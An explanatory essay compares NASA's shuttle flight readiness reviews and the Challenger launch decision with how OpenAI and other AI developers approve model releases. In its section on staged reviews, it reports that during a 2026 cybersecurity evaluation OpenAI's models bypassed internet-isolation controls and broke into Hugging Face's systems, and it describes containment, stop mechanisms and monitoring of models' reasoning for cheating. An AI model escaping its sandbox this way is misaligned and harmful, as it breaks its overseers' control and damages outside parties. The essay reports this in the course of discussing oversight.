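# NASA flight readiness reviews and the Challenger launch decision as a precedent for AI release decisions

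## How NASA clears a launch and how AI developers clear a model

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Rubber O-rings should have sealed a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, but hot gas leaked through it. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' maker, had advised against flying in such cold. The case now comes up in arguments about AI because the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) also put a new model through formal reviews, after which someone must decide whether to release it, based on evidence that other people gathered.

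The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, judged the launch decision flawed but found that NASA had followed its normal review procedure.

### The review chain in 1986

That process centred on the flight readiness review, a conference NASA held about two weeks before each launch to certify every component of the shuttle. NASA numbered the levels of shuttle management from Level IV, the contractors, up to Level I, at headquarters in Washington, and the reviews moved up through the same levels. At each level, people closer to the hardware certified to those further from it that their part was ready.

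The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, the most senior official in the review chain, began the process from headquarters with a directive that set the dates. For Challenger's last flight, which NASA called 51-L, Jesse Moore held the post. He sent his directive on 13 December 1985 and scheduled the Level I review for 15 January. In the first days of January, managers issued further directives at three NASA centres: Kennedy in Florida, which launched the shuttle; Johnson in Texas, which ran the programme; and Marshall in Alabama, which managed the boosters.

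At Level IV, the contractors certified in writing that the elements they had built were ready to fly. Joseph Kilminster, a vice president at Thiokol, signed the certification for 51-L's boosters on 9 January.

The contractors' certificates went to the Level III project managers at Johnson and Marshall, NASA employees who were each responsible for an element of the shuttle. Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters at Marshall. Marshall's project managers also had to present their results to the centre's director, William Lucas. At Kennedy, the director personally chaired the Level III review, which covered launch support.

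At Level II, those responsible for each element certified to Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Johnson, that they had finished manufacturing, assembling, testing and checking it. They also relayed the contractor's assurance that the element's design and performance met the standard. Kilminster and Mulloy both signed an endorsement for the boosters on 15 January, the day of the Level I review.

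The Associate Administrator chaired that last review, with support from NASA's chief engineer, the programme manager, the directors and project managers of the three centres, and senior people from the contractors. On 23 January Moore announced that 51-L was ready to fly, provided that staff closed out the open work and finished the review's remaining action items, and that the countdown went satisfactorily.

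Conditions could change in the two weeks before a launch, so Moore's directive also set up a mission management team. The team took over responsibility for the shuttle's readiness 48 hours before launch and kept it until the crew had left the orbiter after landing and ground staff had made it safe. Its members stayed on call throughout to support the Associate Administrator and the programme manager. One day before the scheduled launch, they held a review called L-1, where they closed out remaining work, discussed new or continuing anomalies, and heard an updated forecast for the launch site and the emergency landing sites around the world. For 51-L, the team met at 11 a.m. on 25 January, when NASA still planned to launch the next day. It reported that all action items were closed. The only issue left to discuss was the weather, because a cold front was approaching with rain.

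Level I and II officials also routinely encouraged people to report new problems between the flight readiness review and the L-1 meeting, and between that meeting and the launch. Managers had other sources of information too. Each flight readiness review covered anomalies from earlier flights, and a joint task force of Thiokol and Marshall engineers spent part of 1985 running small-scale pressure tests related to the booster joint, although it did not report through Level II. The readiness reviews for 51-L alone produced several inches of paper.

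### Criticality, launch limits, waivers and polls

NASA graded parts by the consequences of their failure. A Criticality 1 part had no backup, and its failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle. The booster O-rings had carried that grade since December 1982. The grade did not by itself ground the shuttle, because the shuttle could not fly without such parts.

Launch commit criteria are a different kind of control: written limits on conditions such as weather or temperature, which must be met on the day for the launch to go ahead. Their advantage is that people argue about the limits months in advance, when nobody is waiting on the pad, and only have to check them during the countdown. Weather of this kind delayed Challenger on 27 January, when the mission management team called off a launch attempt because of high crosswinds at the launch site.

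A launch constraint, by contrast, applies to a known problem. It blocks later flights until someone resolves the problem or signs a waiver, which is a decision to fly with a requirement or constraint unmet. After flight 51-B in 1985, engineers found erosion on a secondary O-ring in a booster nozzle joint. Hot gas had burned away some of this backup ring, so the gas must have got past the primary one. In July Mulloy placed a constraint on flight 51-F and those after it, then waived it for six consecutive flights before 51-L. Managers at Level III believed that the joint had ample margin even with some erosion, as long as technicians checked it for leaks at a pressure of 200 pounds per square inch. A single project manager, two levels below the top, could therefore both impose the constraint and lift it.

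The launch procedure includes a go/no-go poll, in which someone calls the roll and each responsible person says whether their area is ready to proceed. The poll puts every specialist on record and gives each of them a chance to object without interrupting anyone. The mission management team used one after the crosswinds on 27 January, when it asked all the relevant staff whether a launch within 24 hours was feasible and whether they knew of any constraint.

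### What NASA does differently today

NASA still uses the flight readiness review and the countdown poll. The largest formal change is in who takes part. NASA's current requirements for managing space flight programmes (NPR 7120.5) provide for technical authorities in engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. These people have authority over the technical requirements, and any waivers to them, independently of the programme manager.

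Different organizations now run the countdown for different vehicles. When astronauts fly to the International Space Station on a SpaceX capsule, NASA and SpaceX hold the readiness review together, but SpaceX's launch team conducts the countdown. For the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, a NASA launch director polls the team during a planned hold with ten minutes left on the clock.

### How OpenAI clears a model

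The AI developer's counterpart to NASA's launch review is the release gate, where the company must decide, on stated evidence, whether a model may move to wider use. OpenAI is a good example because it has put in writing who decides what, mainly in its *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025). The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

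OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release. The framework also covers AI agents for in-house use only, if they are a substantial step beyond what existed before. Existing models are covered too if their conditions of use change a great deal, as when the company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then run and alter). An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the framework applies in doubtful cases.

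Testing comes first. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability and has set two thresholds in each.

| Area | "High" threshold | "Critical" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human help |
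| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or yields a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

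A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development, and the April 2025 text commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would be adequate.

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. Each has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff try to measure the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they run a version that hardly ever refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold,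 or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might include attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by an outside party. The group weighs the scores along with other evidence, including how sound the tests were.

A finding of this kind can come well before release. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest model for two weeks and was delaying its largest planned training run because its next model, Astra, might reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating, which the company had never before given a model. By then, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI regarded its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

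Accounts differ on who does this testing at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had split up its Preparedness team and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said that the research leaders for all three areas report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

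If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm and the measures meant to prevent each one, gives evidence of how well those measures work, and estimates the remaining risk. Staff have to consider harm both from malicious users and from a model that acts harmfully on its own. To address the risk from malicious users, they might argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trusted customers will have access.

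The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and advises whether the model is, in the words of OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "safe enough to deploy". It can recommend release, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The group is supposed to keep its demands as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still dealing with the risk.

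The chief executive or a designee, not the group, makes the final go/no-go decision and accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI states that leadership can act without the group's participation, so that the group cannot block a release by withholding its advice. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair.

The board of directors sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has resolved the safety concerns.

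One clause in the framework comes fairly close to a waiver, though nothing in the framework is called that. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

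### The legal layer

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document refers readers to the older one for details of who approves a release.

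It does widen the range of harms that count. The threshold falls to a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The added risks are nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation (election interference, for example) and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For most of these risks, OpenAI sorts capabilities into three tiers. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to handle that risk mainly by monitoring models after release.

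The new framework also requires OpenAI to explain in a written report why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and to include the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would stop holding. If the risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further measures. For its most capable models, it checks every six months whether the report needs updating. A second board, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees these risks for EU purposes because that company formally provides the models in Europe.

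### Separate reviews for research, staff use and release

Unlike a shuttle, which is either on the ground or in flight, a model can be in heavy use inside the company that develops it for some time before the public sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own staff) and external deployment. To move from one stage to the next, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, according to a detailed summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

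OpenAI tightened these requirements after an incident in July 2026. During an in-house cybersecurity evaluation, its models bypassed the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it believes that alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend, cannot yet be trusted to prevent harm alone. Staff train and test the model in an environment with no internet connection, and software monitors everything the model produces. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, much as a launch controller can hold a countdown.

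When staff start using the model, it leaves that enclosure and can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this step as a major change in risk. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour. A model that writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that does not. In some tests, staff replay records of real work in Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations.

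Public release brings a larger and more varied set of users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. OpenAI therefore runs more evaluations, tries to break the safeguards with an automated attack system, and publishes the results in a document called a system card. Outside parties also test the most capable models. Staff review the alerts from internal use so that they can inform the release decision.

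Alongside these reviews, OpenAI is working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents them as a goal still some way off. Four outside organisations have also begun to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, under a pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

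### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other frontier developers have similar policies. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed internal and external oversight among their shared features. The policies do not all assign the decision to the same people. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided jointly under its Responsible Scaling Policy, while Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named no individual and left approval to "the appropriate corporate governance function".

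## The night before the Challenger launch

After calling off the launch on 27 January, NASA rescheduled Challenger for 9:38 the next morning. The forecast for the night was clear and very cold. Over the next 23 hours, engineers at two contractors raised concerns about the cold, one group about its effect on the boosters and the other about ice. Nobody recorded the telephone conference in which Thiokol first opposed the launch and then approved it. The record consists of charts, a few people's notes and what the participants told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident in the following weeks. The participants disagreed on several important points.

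### How the joint was meant to seal

Each booster was made of steel segments stacked end to end. At each joint, a tongue on the rim of one segment (the tang) fitted into a two-pronged slot on the next (the clevis), and 177 steel pins held the two segments together, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*. Two O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint in grooves. The primary ring was nearer the burning propellant, and the secondary ring sat behind it as a backup. Putty in front of both rings shielded them from gas at 5,800 degrees.

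This kind of O-ring needs pressure to seal. At ignition, gas broke through the putty, pushed the primary ring across its groove and squeezed it into the narrow gap between tang and clevis, sealing the gap. Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, told the Presidential Commission that the ring moved about 50 to 60 milliseconds after ignition, at about 30 pounds per square inch. After about 170 milliseconds, at 200 pounds per square inch, the joint began to bend noticeably and the gap widened, which engineers called joint rotation. Thiokol had originally calculated that pressure would close the gap, but measurements showed that pressure opened it. A ring already wedged in place would normally hold, but one that had not yet sealed might be unable to follow the metal as it moved away.

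The leak check made it harder for the primary ring to seal. During assembly, technicians pumped gas between the rings, which pushed the secondary ring to the side of its groove where it would seal but pushed the primary ring away from its sealing side, back towards the propellant. At ignition, the primary ring therefore had to slide a few hundredths of an inch before it could seal, while the secondary ring was already in position.

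Cold made the O-rings slower to seal. Rubber hardens as it cools, and the O-rings' hardness rose from a specified 75, on the scale engineers used, to 84 at 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 92 at 30. Hard rubber takes longer to squeeze into a gap and longer to spring back after being compressed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The cold also shrinks the ring a little and thickens the grease around it.

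Boisjoly feared that the cold might delay the primary ring's sealing long enough for both rings to fail. Bench tests suggested that the secondary ring could seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but he no longer thought it had a high probability of sealing between 170 and 330 milliseconds. Mulloy and George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, accepted that a cold primary ring might seal late and let more gas past. But they argued that this gas would immediately press on the secondary ring and seal it before the joint had opened.

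### The afternoon of 27 January

At about 1 p.m. Eastern time, Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motor under Mulloy, asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had any concerns about the predicted cold. The question went by telephone to Thiokol's plant in Utah. Mulloy's staff checked two other parts of the boosters, the recovery batteries and the fuel modules, and expected both to stay within their temperature limits. At 2 p.m. Mulloy told the mission management team that the boosters posed no constraint. The team expected temperatures in the low twenties for about 11 hours and discussed drains, emergency showers and the fire suppression system, but nobody mentioned O-rings. The team decided to continue the countdown, and its members were to call if any problem came up.

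Half an hour later Robert Ebeling, who managed final assembly of the motor at Thiokol, called an hour-long meeting of engineers. He remembered them as adamant in their concern about the cold, because the forecast was "way below our data base" and below the temperatures for which they had qualified the motor.

Ebeling then telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, and told him the forecast was 18 degrees. McDonald got a newer forecast, with a low of 22 degrees around 6 a.m. and 26 at launch time. He told Ebeling to bring in Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, and to have the engineers recommend a temperature for launch and justify it. He said this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". McDonald also asked Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy to set up a conference call.

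On the first call, at 5:45 p.m., the line was poor and the participants had no charts in front of them. Hardy was at home and could barely hear, and nobody could reach Mulloy. According to the Commission's chronology, Thiokol wanted to delay the launch until noon or the afternoon of the next day. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, heard a recommendation to delay. Stanley Reinartz, who supervised both Lovingood and Mulloy, heard only questions that the right people needed to look into. The participants agreed to hold a second call that evening, once Thiokol had faxed its data.

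Lovingood wanted more senior people on that second call: Lucas, who was Marshall's director, and James Kingsbury, its head of science and engineering. At about 6:30 p.m. he phoned Reinartz at his motel and said that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and that Reinartz ought to alert Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II. Reinartz did not alert Aldrich. He told the Presidential Commission that he had wanted to understand the situation fully first. At about 7 p.m. he and Mulloy went to see Lucas and Kingsbury at the motel and told them about the concern and the planned call. Reinartz could not recall passing on the suggestion that they take part. Lucas asked them to keep him informed.

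### The 8:45 teleconference

The call began half an hour late because the charts were still coming through. The 34 participants were at the Thiokol plant in Utah, at Marshall and at Kennedy. *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, a Thiokol engineer's account from the Online Ethics Center, describes the hurried preparation of fourteen charts, some of them handwritten.

Boisjoly explained why he expected cold O-rings to seal late. His main evidence from flight was the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53 degrees and more soot got past the primary ring than on any other launch. Somebody replied that soot had also got past on a launch at 75 degrees. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not. He had been trying to get more data since October. He knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data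 base".

Lund presented his conclusions last and recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53 degrees, the lowest temperature at which any had flown. Mulloy then asked Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president who signed for the boosters, for his own recommendation. Kilminster said that, given the engineers' advice, he could not recommend a launch.

Mulloy found the conclusion surprising and challenged its logic. He said that soot had got past primary rings at various temperatures and that hardened rings had sealed in pressure tests. In two further tests at 30 degrees, he said, a ring had sealed as fast as it would have to in flight, though he conceded to the Commission that the test device was not a real joint. He also argued that if the primary ring failed, the secondary was already in position.

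The O-rings' Criticality 1 grade meant that there was no backup, so members of the Commission asked how anyone could count on the secondary ring. Mulloy and Hardy replied that the grade reflected what might happen after the joint had rotated, and that until then there were two working seals. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, said that senior officials up to Level I had signed off on the grade, and that it would concern her if engineers could set it aside the day before a launch.

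Reinartz then asked Hardy for his opinion. All accounts agree that Hardy used the word "appalled". Boisjoly, McDonald, Lund and Thiokol's Jerald Mason remembered him as appalled at the recommendation. Hardy testified that he had said "somewhat appalled" and was referring to how Thiokol interpreted some of its data. Thiokol's tests showed that cold rubber sprang back slowly, which would matter once the joint had opened, but Hardy thought Thiokol was wrongly applying them to the first milliseconds. In the same statement he said that he would not recommend launching against Thiokol's objection. Mulloy, Reinartz and Boisjoly all confirmed this.

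Mulloy's best-known remark, as the press quoted it, was, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, but that the quotation was out of context. He believed that only the people in the room with him at Kennedy had heard them, and he could not remember whether he had spoken during Thiokol's later private discussion or after it. He said his point was that no launch commit criterion existed for the temperature of the joint. In his view, Thiokol was in effect proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and a limit of 53 degrees might keep the shuttle on the ground until spring.

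Mulloy and Hardy both denied pressuring Thiokol. They said they tested any recommendation this way, whether it was for or against a launch. Mason, the senior vice president in charge of the Utah plant, said the remarks had made little difference to him. He thought they had probably affected the engineers more than the managers.

### The caucus

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. In a closed session with the Presidential Commission on 10 February, McDonald said that NASA had not found the recommendation acceptable and that Thiokol "was directed to reassess all the data". Mulloy denied this and said that Thiokol itself had asked for the break.

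Just before the line went silent, McDonald spoke for the first time. He asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary O-ring was in position to seal. Mulloy, Hardy and Reinartz took this as support for launching, which affected how they interpreted his later comments that night.

The five-minute caucus lasted thirty minutes. About ten engineers sat with Mason, Kilminster, Lund and Calvin Wiggins, who ran Thiokol's space division. Boisjoly recalled that Mason opened by saying they needed to make a management decision. Mason said they then discussed tests in which engineers had cut pieces out of O-rings. The rings still sealed with cuts an eighth of an inch deep, about three times the worst erosion on the January 1985 flight. Managers concluded that a primary ring that was slow to seal could lose a good deal of material and still work.

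Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson walked up the table, put a notepad in front of the managers and sketched the joint again, but stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the two flights, then gave up too. He testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching before or during the caucus.

Mason then repeated that they had to make a management decision. According to Boisjoly, he told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Wiggins made the decision among themselves. Boisjoly said that nobody polled the engineers or asked them to help write the new rationale. He accepted that managers had the right to overrule an engineer after hearing him out, but he left the room "feeling badly defeated".

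Lund and Mason remembered the last stage as a calm, rational discussion of the engineering that ended in a judgement call because people interpreted the facts differently. Rogers, the Commission's chairman, asked Lund why he had changed his mind when he changed hats. Lund answered that Thiokol had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, and had been unable to prove it.

Thiokol had muted its line, so the people at Marshall and Kennedy heard none of this. They held their own discussions. At Marshall, Hardy went over the data with several advisers and found no disagreement. He learned only after the accident that Ben Powers, a solid rocket specialist there, had told his supervisor and the chief engineer for the boosters that he was concerned about the O-rings.

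At Kennedy, McDonald argued with Mulloy and Reinartz about the temperature range Thiokol had qualified the motor for, which McDonald understood to be 40 to 90 degrees. Mulloy said the range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was then about 55. McDonald called that "asinine", because so large a mass of propellant insulates itself so well that hours of extreme cold would hardly change the average. He could see why NASA disputed the 53-degree limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40. Mulloy thought 40 made no sense as a fallback, because if the data showed danger below 53 degrees, 40 was dangerous too. He also cited a separate requirement that the motor work in air at 31 degrees. But when the Commission asked him about tests of the putty and O-ring together, he knew of none colder than 40 degrees.

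Reinartz said he found it strange that Thiokol had been ready to launch at about 40 degrees on the morning of the 27th but had asked for 53 some 12 hours later. He was speaking at a press conference the day after he and his colleagues finished testifying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*. A Thiokol official told the Associated Press that 40 degrees was within the booster's operating specifications, but that temperatures in the mid-twenties might have raised a further "danger flag".

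### Thiokol's new recommendation

Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m., read the new rationale from a notepad and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody answered, including Boisjoly, who was in Utah, and McDonald, who was sitting opposite Reinartz. Boisjoly testified that he saw no point in trying any further. Lovingood said he took the silence and the new recommendation to mean Thiokol was unanimous. Hardy testified that he would not have accepted the recommendation if Kilminster had told him all the engineers were still opposed.

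Hardy asked Thiokol to put its recommendation to launch in writing, and Kilminster signed it and faxed it at about 11:45 p.m. In the fax, Thiokol conceded most of what its engineers had argued: colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat, more gas might get past the primary ring than in January 1985, and the temperature data were not conclusive. Thiokol based its case for launching on the margin against erosion and on the secondary ring, which it said would seat if the primary did not. According to some testimony, McDonald was asked to sign. Mulloy said he knew nothing of such a request, which would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all of Thiokol's flight readiness documents.

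McDonald kept objecting after the call. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's qualified range. He gave three reasons for calling off the launch: the O-rings, ice on the pad, and heavy seas that were driving back the booster recovery ships. According to the Commission's chronology, he was told that these matters were not his concern and would be passed on in an advisory capacity. Reinartz remembered a milder version, in which McDonald listed what he would consider if he were launch director.

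### Who knew by morning

Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 to talk about the recovery ships. The seas were outside an advisory limit in the launch commit criteria, so they had to discuss them, and NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes. Aldrich decided to go ahead. Neither man told him about the argument over the O-rings. Mulloy later testified that it "was clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved." He explained that no launch commit criterion covered the joint and that, in his judgement, launching required no waiver.

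Reinartz told a member of the Commission that he was the person who had decided not to take the matter to Level II. He believed that Thiokol and Marshall's engineers had examined the concern and now agreed. Lovingood had advised alerting Aldrich, but he gave that advice when a delay looked likely and said he had never meant it to apply if they decided to launch. Reinartz conceded that in hindsight it might have been better to inform Level II, though he doubted that Aldrich would have learned anything that would have changed the outcome. He was less apologetic at the press conference, where he said that not everything could go to the top of an organization and that "decisions have to be made at every level".

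Lucas heard the result at about 5 a.m., when he met Reinartz and Mulloy at the launch control centre. Reinartz testified that he told Lucas about Thiokol's initial recommendation against launching, its later reversal and Marshall's support. Lucas at first said he had heard only that some people at Thiokol were concerned about the weather and that the concern had been resolved. Under questioning, he agreed that he had also heard that some of them initially opposed a launch below 53 degrees. He had seen Kilminster's fax and considered the matter closed. He did not tell Aldrich or Moore, at the top of the review chain, because as Marshall's director he was outside the line that reported to them on launches. He said he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers were opposed.

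Rogers asked Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and Kennedy Space Center director Richard Smith whether they had known before the launch that Thiokol had objected. All four said no. When Moore, Aldrich and Thomas reviewed the flight, they also had not known about the earlier launch constraint on the O-rings or Mulloy's waivers of it. Thomas said that if they had had Thiokol's information, they would not have launched below 53 degrees.

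### Ice on the pad

The other concern was ice on the launch pad. It came from Rockwell, which built the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew. Staff had left water trickling through the pad's pipes to keep them from bursting. The drains overflowed, wind spread the water, and it froze. An inspection team that reached the pad at 1:30 a.m. found icicles up to a foot long on the service tower and sheets of ice on the launch platform. There was also ice on the crew's emergency escape route.

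Rockwell's engineers in California watched the pad on television. They thought wind would not carry falling ice as far as the orbiter, but they could not predict where ice on the platform would go when the engines lit. It might ricochet, or the boosters might suck it in with the surrounding air, and it could damage the tiles that protected the orbiter from heat. Rocco Petrone, who headed Rockwell's shuttle work, told his managers at Kennedy to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch.

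That message came across less strongly at the mission management team's 9 a.m. meeting. Robert Glaysher, a Rockwell vice president, testified that he had said, "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly." His colleague Martin Cioffoletti thought Aldrich had understood that they were not in favour of launching. Aldrich remembered Glaysher declining to give an unqualified go because the ice posed a small additional risk that nobody could quantify. He did not remember Glaysher asking NASA to stop. Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering at Kennedy, did not hear a no-go either. Even Rockwell's vice president of engineering, John Peller, said he had never used the term "no-go". NASA engineers had calculated that ice falling from the tower would miss the orbiter, and all three NASA managers Aldrich asked recommended going ahead.

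The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and noted that the company did not object again after the meeting. It still considered it questionable to launch with so much ice on the pad, though it determined that the ice did not cause the accident.

On its second inspection, between about 7 and 9 a.m., the ice team had also measured the boosters' surface temperatures with an infrared instrument. It recorded 23 degrees on the left booster and 9 degrees on the right, figures later corrected to 33 and 19. Two team members, Charles Stevenson and B. K. Davis, discussed the low reading and suspected it was wrong. They did not report it to the rest of the launch team because no launch commit criterion set a limit for the boosters' surface temperature.

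### The launch

The team cleared more ice from the platform at 10:30 a.m., when the air had warmed to about 35 degrees. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m., two hours later than planned. The crew members were Francis Scobee, Michael Smith, Ellison Onizuka, Judith Resnik, Ronald McNair, Christa McAuliffe and Gregory Jarvis.

Within a second of liftoff, black smoke was puffing from a joint near the bottom of the right booster, three or four times a second. According to the Online Ethics Center, its colour suggested that hot gas was eroding the O-rings. By the end of the first minute, a small, steady flame had appeared. The airflow bent the flame towards the external tank, which held the liquid hydrogen and oxygen for the main engines, and it burned through the tank wall. At 73 seconds the escaping hydrogen and oxygen ignited almost explosively, and Challenger broke apart.

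## The Rogers Commission's view: schedule pressure and blocked information

In its June 1986 report, the Rogers Commission blamed the accident on the booster joint and treated the launch decision as a contributing cause. It attributed that decision to missing information. Moore and Aldrich, the two most senior officials in the review chain, were unaware of the recent trouble with the O-rings and of the dispute with Thiokol, and did not clearly understand Rockwell's worry about the ice. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all this.

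### What the readiness reviews left out

None of the paperwork for 51-L's readiness reviews mentioned a problem with the O-rings, including Kilminster's certification of 9 January and the endorsement that he and Mulloy signed six days later. After the accident, Aldrich went through the reports on earlier flights and found one discussion of O-ring erosion that included figures, from the review for flight 41-C in the spring of 1984. In early 1985 the booster managers referred to that discussion instead of presenting new data. From then on they reported each new case as another instance of erosion and of no concern.

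One of those reviews shows how detail was lost. On flight 51-C, in January 1985, hot gas got past the primary O-ring (engineers called this blow-by) in two field joints, the joints between booster segments that workers assembled at the launch site. Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to a review at Marshall, which included a statement that low temperature had made blow-by more likely. For the Level I review on 21 February, the analysis was cut to a single chart that described the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and didn't mention temperature.

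Aldrich also described several ways the system had bypassed him. Projects had to log each in-flight anomaly and send it to his office to be closed, but the booster project did not class erosion as an anomaly, so it did not report erosion to him. In the summer of 1985 Marshall and headquarters reviewed the joint problem without involving his office. Marshall then ordered new motor casings to test improved joints, using money that came directly from headquarters. Aldrich said if he had controlled that budget, he would have realised something was going on.

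Mulloy remembered it differently. When Rogers asked whom he had told about the O-rings, he replied, "Everyone, sir," and said this could be confirmed in the readiness records. The Commission found no confirmation there and called this disturbing.

### The constraint and its six waivers

The damage on flight 51-B, which led Mulloy to impose the launch constraint, was far worse than Thiokol had predicted. Gas burned away 0.171 inches of the primary O-ring, but Thiokol had calculated a maximum of 0.070 inches in February 1985. The backup ring lost 0.032 inches, eight times the predicted maximum.

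NASA's rules required project offices to report launch constraints to Level II, but Mulloy's office did not. The Commission searched the briefing papers for the readiness reviews and found no mention of the constraint or any waiver. Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known about the constraint either, although the company's letters cited the number of the problem report that imposed it.

People also disagreed about what a constraint meant. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, thought NASA could not launch until everyone agreed the problem was under control. Mulloy thought he had to "address" the latest damage at each readiness review by showing that it was within past experience and that the earlier reasons for flying still held. On that reading, he could keep satisfying the constraint without anyone repairing the joint.

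By January 1986 even this check had failed. In December Thiokol had asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, though Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. When asked why he had written the memo making this request, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Kingsbury, Marshall's head of science and engineering, wanted long-open problems closed. Mulloy and Wear testified that they had rejected the request, but that the staff who ran the tracking system had marked the problem closed by mistake. As a result, they said, nobody raised it as an open constraint at the reviews for 51-L.

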